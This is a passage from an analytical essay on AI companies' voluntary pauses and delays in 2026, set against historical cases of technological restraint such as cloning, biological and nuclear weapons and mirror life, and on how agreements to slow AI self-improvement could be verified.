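In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) used a more detailed model of AI progress. He estimates that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are median results with wide uncertainty, and the estimates for the longer wait generously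 assume that it applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Lifland calls the 14-day wait non-negligible and values it partly as practice.

He thinks the pretraining delay achieves less, though it sounds longer. He estimates from his model that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's research continues while the big training run waits. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a company can lose much of its lead in releasing a product while the field develops dangerous capabilities almost as soon as it would have anyway.

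Outsiders can't yet tell how much Anthropic gave up. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time to refine them, as it might have done anyway. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could help settle this by reporting what the company had scheduled for November and how it used its chips instead. They could also check who decides whether a model "advances the frontier", since a company could avoid the wait by describing a large advance as several small ones.

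### Whether Anthropic drives the race

The harshest criticism came before the November essay, on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. In *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute accused the company of warning about self-improvement in public while pursuing it as fast as possible. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies". The institute points out that Anthropic told prospective investors that self-improvement was a competitive advantage, and that a leaked 2023 presentation offered investors an algorithm for AI that teaches itself.

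The charge is stronger about the speed of the race than about its existence. OpenAI set its own dates for an automated AI researcher, and would presumably have wanted one even if Anthropic did not exist. But if METR is right that Anthropic has doubled its pace, and Google DeepMind is right that its own work had not sped up, Anthropic may well be setting the speed that others feel they must match. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but notes that Amodei was asking for a slower race while winning it, and doubts that the industry should be left to police itself.

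Amodei answers with what he calls a Race to the Top. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence but also accelerates everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. Since Amodei concedes that a company can set a good example from second place, Mowshowitz doubts that the extra influence justifies the acceleration.

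The summer pauses offer a little evidence on whether companies copy each other's restraint. OpenAI announced a pause and Anthropic then disclosed one, so OpenAI may have set the example as much as Anthropic did. But both companies had just had incidents, and similar problems could have led each to pause without copying the other.

The deeper dispute is about what would happen if Anthropic stopped alone. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends the company with rough figures: perhaps an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, and 60% if a rival does. On those numbers, stopping looks like a mistake. But they leave out the possibility that stopping would persuade others to slow down. Suppose a joint slowdown would raise the chance of success to 95%, and that Anthropic's stopping would bring one about with probability *x*. Stopping then gives

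0.60 + 0.35*x*,

which exceeds 0.80 when *x* is above about 57%. If Anthropic has only an even chance of finishing first, carrying on gives 0.70, and *x* needs to exceed only about 29%. Nobody knows *x*, and I would not trust anyone's figure for the other probabilities either, but much of the disagreement between Häggström and Amodei seems to come down to it.

### How rivals responded

Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI endorsed the September essay within 24 hours. Bloomberg reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) that Altman accepted that a shift towards safety would have downsides but thought it worthwhile. But endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out. Martin describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic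 nor OpenAI wants to slow down without an assurance that the other will too.

On the day of Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve. They also said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

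One proposal is to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and a better model scores lower. Companies could compare scores fairly easily if they used the same text. But a developer can use reinforcement learning to make a model far more agentic without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity could do little to limit agency.

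Investors and customers had mixed reactions. AI shares fell after the September essay, but Anthropic's rose 15.9% on the day it announced the pretraining delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Many things move a share price in a day, so this is weak evidence that investors liked the delay, though they evidently didn't panic. *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* (Hornstein) reports that the pledges to slow down worried some start-ups that depend on the two companies' models.

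### The pattern across the cases

The table codes the cases in the same way. Two of the entries are policies, and the judgements about who led are rough.

| What the company held back | Cost | Led? | Rivals matched? | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude (Anthropic, 2022) | Chance to be first | Among leaders | Google for a time, not OpenAI | Under a year | Released after ChatGPT |
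| Training without adequate safeguards (Anthropic policy, 2023) | No announced pause | Not clearly | Partly | 29 months | Anthropic dropped the promise |
| Voice cloning (OpenAI, 2024) | Small | No | No | At least a year | Still limited in March 2025 |
| Unreadable reasoning (several developers) | Small so far | Varies | Partly | Since 2024 | Continuing at OpenAI in August 2026 |
| Release without set safeguards (OpenAI policy, 2025) | Unknown | Among leaders | Exception if they don't | Since April 2025 | Rewriting began in August 2026 |
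| Public access to Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | Wider sales | Yes | Partly, later | Months | Successor by July |
| Some training (OpenAI, summer 2026) | Research delays, more computing | Among leaders | Yes | Two weeks, longer for large runs | Resumed under stricter controls |
| Some training (Anthropic, summer 2026) | Undisclosed | Among leaders | Yes | Several weeks | Resumed |
| Training of top models (OpenAI, September 2026) | "Real", but undisclosed | Among leaders | None known | Under eight weeks | Resumed by 23 October |
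| Next pretraining run (Anthropic, November 2026) | Part of its lead | Yes | None known | At least six weeks | Due to start in January |
| Using new models to improve later ones (Anthropic, November 2026) | Slower research | Yes | None known | 14 days per model | Experiment continuing |

These companies delayed a release, limited who could use a model, or stopped training while they repaired something. Their choices changed how a property reached people and postponed its arrival by weeks or months. None of the companies gave up agency or partial self-improvement, and none planned to do without a property that it expected to be very valuable.

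When companies were not waiting to finish a repair, they held features back longest where doing so meant giving up little. OpenAI could do without selling cloned voices, and developers have not yet had to give up much to keep reasoning readable. Where holding back meant giving up a lot, companies stopped when a rival went ahead, as with the first Claude, or when they had made their repairs, as with the pauses of 2026. Leading the field seems to have made Anthropic's November delay easier, but the first Claude shows that a company near the front can still suddenly lose its reason to wait.

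So few cases can't establish much more than that. Four of the refusals in the table were of something valuable and have clearly ended: the first Claude and the three training pauses of the summer and September. All four lasted less than a year. Even if they were a random sample of such refusals, the true share lasting more than a year could be as high as 53%, using the usual 95% limit:

1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53.

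The refusals in the table are also far from a random sample. Three were meant to last less than a year, and all three came within a few months after related incidents. Every refusal with a single named company was by Anthropic or OpenAI. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers may have held back more than anyone knows, or much less.

Better records would help more than further argument over these few cases. Evaluators with access inside the companies could log each time managers seriously considered holding something back, what they decided and what they expected rivals to do. They could publish the log after a year or two, when competitors would learn little from it. It would include decisions to hold back that were never announced and, more usefully, cases where a company considered holding back but went ahead.

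## Refusal by agreement, in other technologies and in AI

AI companies have so far held features back independently, sometimes after similar accidents. They have never agreed to leave out something that all of them wanted. The best evidence on whether such an agreement could last comes from technologies that whole professions or groups of countries turned down.

Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) surveys technologies that were abandoned or never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. Soviet officials cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. In an online comment, Maas counted about 160 candidate cases, many of which he had not yet analysed properly.

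Some of these cases were not refusals. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody thought of it. Maas says Americans turned away from electric cars after 1900 because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but buyers may also have preferred petrol cars because they could travel further. He also warns that real refusals can be overlooked. Once a government has abandoned a weapon, people tend to assume it would never have worked, and a weapon nobody built leaves few traces. We therefore can't use a long list of cases to work out how often restraint succeeds.

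Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, looked for valuable technologies that people slowed for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think, and that people who worry about AI often treat any pressure at all as irresistible. She also points out that if a kind of AI would probably destroy its makers, they have no more reason to build it than to build a useless machine. The same is true in Conitzer's game when the expected damage exceeds the benefit, and the difficulty then is getting developers to agree about the danger.

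AI Impacts, Grace's research group, uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. These cases are the most useful for thinking about AI, since a company can profit from an agent that harms strangers.

### Five technologies compared

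| Technology | Advantage forgone | Substitutes | Can others see cheating? | How long restraint has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Slow for a country, wanted by few parents | IVF, donors, adoption | Poorly | Since 1997, with no confirmed birth |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Poorly | Since 1975, though the Soviet Union cheated for about 17 years |
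| Nuclear weapons | Very large | A nuclear-armed ally | Fairly well | Since 1970, with four new nuclear states |
| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year in some countries | Coal, gas, hydropower, later wind and solar | Very well | Since 1987 in Italy, never worldwide |
| Mirror life | Modest | Making the same molecules chemically | Partly, through purchases | Since December 2024 |

Scottish scientists announced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Within a year, European countries had begun signing a protocol against cloning people. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, which 34 countries opposed. Still, no one has produced convincing evidence of a cloned child. Besides being illegal, early attempts would have been cruel, because many cloned animals die before or soon after birth. Violations would be hard to detect. The world learned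 that a Chinese scientist had edited the genes of human embryos only in late 2018, after the first babies were born. China then imprisoned him, which suggests that the norm had force even in a country that might have gained from the research.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspectors. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, when it already had nuclear weapons and many of its experts doubted that germs would be useful in war. The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly expanded its own programme, employing tens of thousands of people behind a civilian front. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted in 1992 that it had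 existed.

The treaty still held back most countries, and Soviet cheating did not start a new race, partly because others knew so little about it. A secret weapon is also of limited use, since a government can't deter anyone with a weapon it denies having. The need for secrecy would restrain an AI developer much less, because a company that secretly broke a pause on self-improvement could sell the resulting better models without admitting how it had made them.

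Nuclear weapons are easier to detect. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country needs to make them, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants and a place to build and test the device. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today, and Maas reports that countries abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 programmes they had started or considered. Many of these countries were relying on an ally's weapons or responding to an ally's pressure. But other countries can detect a programme and still fail to stop it, as happened with North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

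A country can refuse nuclear power by itself. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates resistance to it from the cancellation of a Californian plant in 1964, followed by Italy's referendum in 1987 and Germany's decision in 2011 to close its reactors. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that safety rules have made plants ten times as expensive to build in the United States. Regulators had little reason to relax the rules, because the public would blame them for an accident but give them little credit for cheap power. Building fewer plants also gave the industry less practice, so costs stopped falling and reactors became easier to refuse, the reverse of the momentum Hughes describes.

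The gains from reactors were also widely spread. Cleaner air benefits everyone a little, and no company can charge for it. AI Impacts considers uncertainty about who could collect the gains to be the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI developers can collect much more of an agent's value by selling subscriptions.

### Mirror life

All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" components. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria recognise molecules by their shape, so they might fail to stop it. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such a bacterium could spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Some of these 38 scientists had hoped to create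 mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the bacteria were a major danger.

The scientists wanted to stop one property of the technology, self-replication. They recommended no new limits on making single mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and could make good drugs because they break down slowly in the body. But they recommended preventing anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, because someone who had those would be close to having the organism. They also rejected building a mirror bacterium that could live only in a laboratory, since others could then remove its safeguards fairly easily.

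Scientists appear to have complied. Two of the signers wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes an international code of conduct as a step towards regulation. ECOticias reports that two funders have said they will not pay for such work and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium.

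Scientists have given up little so far by agreeing not to build mirror bacteria. They could not have built one in 2024, and participants in a workshop for the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) still listed an artificial cell among the significant technical challenges. The agreement will be harder to keep when a drug company could save money by breaking it. A small scientific community can also change its mind quickly. Climate scientists long avoided research on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

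Still, the scientists escaped Collingridge's dilemma because they understood a specific danger before anyone had invested much in the technology. AI developers could draw a similar line at full self-improvement, but stopping the steps leading up to it would be harder, since these include coding agents that companies already sell and use every day.

### Whether people can forget how to build something

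MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) that people can partly uninvent a technology, contrary to a common argument against giving one up. Building a bomb requires tacit knowledge, skill that people can't fully write down and have to learn from one another or by trial and error. If the designers retire without training successors, their skill is lost.

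The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected bomb design to be easy once they had the plutonium or uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join the design laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet physicists set out to copy it, with Stalin's full support, and needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain took longer still, although some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

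Missing skill can't explain all of these delays. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country ruined by war, and that may well have been the slower part. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly. Their evidence supports the claim that a disarmed world would have some years of warning, but not that it would be safe forever. Ritchie (2023) adds in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that making disarmament last would mean taking apart the whole system of materials, skills and institutions, and changing what the weapons mean to people.

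Forgetting would protect people much less against AI. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's distinction between tacit knowledge and knowledge that people can store and copy in computer files. A trained model is such a file, so a thief who copied it and had enough chips could use its abilities the same day, without repeating the training. Current models can also do much of the work of building new ones.

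### Testing the Mechanize rule

Barnett and colleagues say that restraint fails when a technology offers quick, overwhelming advantages that nothing else can provide. A fair test of this claim has to judge those advantages by what people expected beforehand.

Cloning, nuclear power and mirror life all fit the rule. In 1997 no government had good reason to think that cloned babies would help it win a war or a market within a few years. Coal and gas plants were already supplying electricity when campaigners first blocked reactors. Adamala and colleagues named other ways to make mirror molecules in the same paper in which they urged restraint. So Barnett and colleagues don't need hindsight to explain these cases. But the cases support only the easier half of the argument, that people can refuse a technology when they have little to lose or can get its benefits another way. They can't show what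 happens when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else can provide.

Biological weapons fit the rule less neatly. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons as a substitute, yet the United States gave up germ warfare while the Soviet Union built a huge programme. Someone applying the rule in 1970 would have got different answers from officials in Washington and Moscow, because the size of an advantage depends partly on who is judging it, as constructivists would expect.

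Only nuclear weapons clearly meet all three conditions, and whether refusal failed in their case depends on what "fails" means. Barnett and colleagues mean that nobody prevented the bomb from existing. But most countries that considered building one don't have one. Barnett and colleagues could answer that West Germany and South Korea had American protection as a substitute, which was clear at the time. South Africa is harder to explain. It had no nuclear ally, built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990. Plausibly, the bombs had lost their value because the Cold War was ending and the government expected to hand over power. But few people would have predicted this in 1985, so the rule explains this exception only in hindsight.

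If agents and automated research are as valuable as developers expect, nuclear weapons are the closest of the five precedents. They suggest that an agreement could limit how many companies or countries have AI systems with a dangerous property, but not prevent such systems entirely. That would be a great success for some dangers, but AI Impacts warns that it might not be enough for AI. Two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as risky as one, whereas a single very powerful AI system might endanger everyone.

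Maas lists other reasons for caution. Technologies were easier to abandon when they needed long development with no profitable product along the way, or when a single institution controlled them. But AI companies earn money at every stage, and several are close to the frontier.

### Anthropic's offer and the problem of checking

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that, given reliable ways to check on rivals, it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, verifiably did the same. This is an expectation, not a promise, and Anthropic gives up nothing until others meet the condition. It could still be useful. If the AI race is a Stag Hunt, in which each player will hold back as long as the others do, several sincere offers of this kind could be enough for them all to hold back once the companies had a way to check on one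 another.

Anthropic thinks checking compliance would be much harder for AI than for missiles. Satellites can photograph both missile silos and data centres, but a silo has one purpose, while a data centre's chips can do many kinds of work. An outsider may be unable to tell whether they are training a new AI model or updating a search engine. Self-improvement is even harder to spot, because a company's AI agents might be writing code for its next model on the same chips that serve its customers.

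Forbidden work is also harder to catch when it takes less time. If inspectors had a 10% chance each month of noticing it, they would have about a 98% chance of catching a missile base that took three years to build, but only about a 27% chance of catching a training run that took three months.

And a cheat may have more to gain. Let *g* be the gain from cheating unnoticed, *p* the penalty for getting caught and *d* the chance of getting caught. If a cheat who gets caught gains nothing, cheating pays when

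(1 − *d*)*g* > *dp*, or *d* < *g*/(*g* + *p*).

A detection rate just above 50% is enough to deter cheating if the gain from cheating equals the penalty, but the rate has to exceed 95% if the gain is 19 times the penalty. One extra missile adds little to an arsenal of hundreds, while a developer that kept training as its rivals paused could take the lead in the field.

Anthropic cites the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as its example of successful verification. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Anthropic notes that such arrangements took decades to build and that AI leaves much less time. The treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile. Good inspection can reveal a violation, but governments still have to decide how to respond.

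Companies would also have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides whether someone has broken it. Evaluators working inside every frontier company could check far more than a satellite can, since they could see which models staff were using and for what. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let evaluators in. An agreement would need the same access at their American rivals and at Chinese developers.

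Martin describes another obstacle, a "collective fatalism" in the industry. People there believe that if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will, so they consider an indefinite pause impractical and hope only to slow down enough to get safeguards in place. The nuclear record partly counters this fatalism, because most countries never acquired the bomb after it was invented.

### What governments did in 2026

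On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability levels.

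The signers included the leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The leading AI companies are mostly American, with Chinese rivals some months behind, so the signers have little direct control over what those companies build. They could keep untested models out of their own markets, and together they are rich enough for that to matter. But a company shut out of those markets could still train the model and use it in its own research. The people who called for restraint on mirror life, by contrast, included those who might have built it.

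The signers didn't ask anyone to give up agency or self-improvement. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a response for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) demanded that governments press companies to restrict recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have made it safe. He says that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has urged the same. Amodei's proposed law has a similar aim, but Brakel does not say where his limit should be. Banning any use of AI in AI research would by now mean giving up a great deal, while banning only AI research done without people would change little.

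Brakel also wants governments to pay for technology that could verify how AI chips are used, so that a future agreement could include both the United States and China. The two countries began talking in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that he gave no details, and that China's account referred to keeping AI under human control.

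The most specific result came from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this commitment. Even a written promise would be very hard to check, because neither side can see whether the other's officers considered a target or approved it without thinking, and engineers could remove the approval step with a software update.

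The American government acted much more forcefully at home. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement in which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

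So a government can take a leading model off the market without passing a new law, and it can restrain two rivals in the same year, neither of which could restrain the other. But this withdrawal lasted 19 days and applied to whole models rather than a particular feature. To stop self-improvement, officials would need to know what a company does with its models internally and be willing to intervene. They would also need to accept the economic cost, in a country where, as Martin notes, AI investment may reach 2.5% of GDP in 2027.
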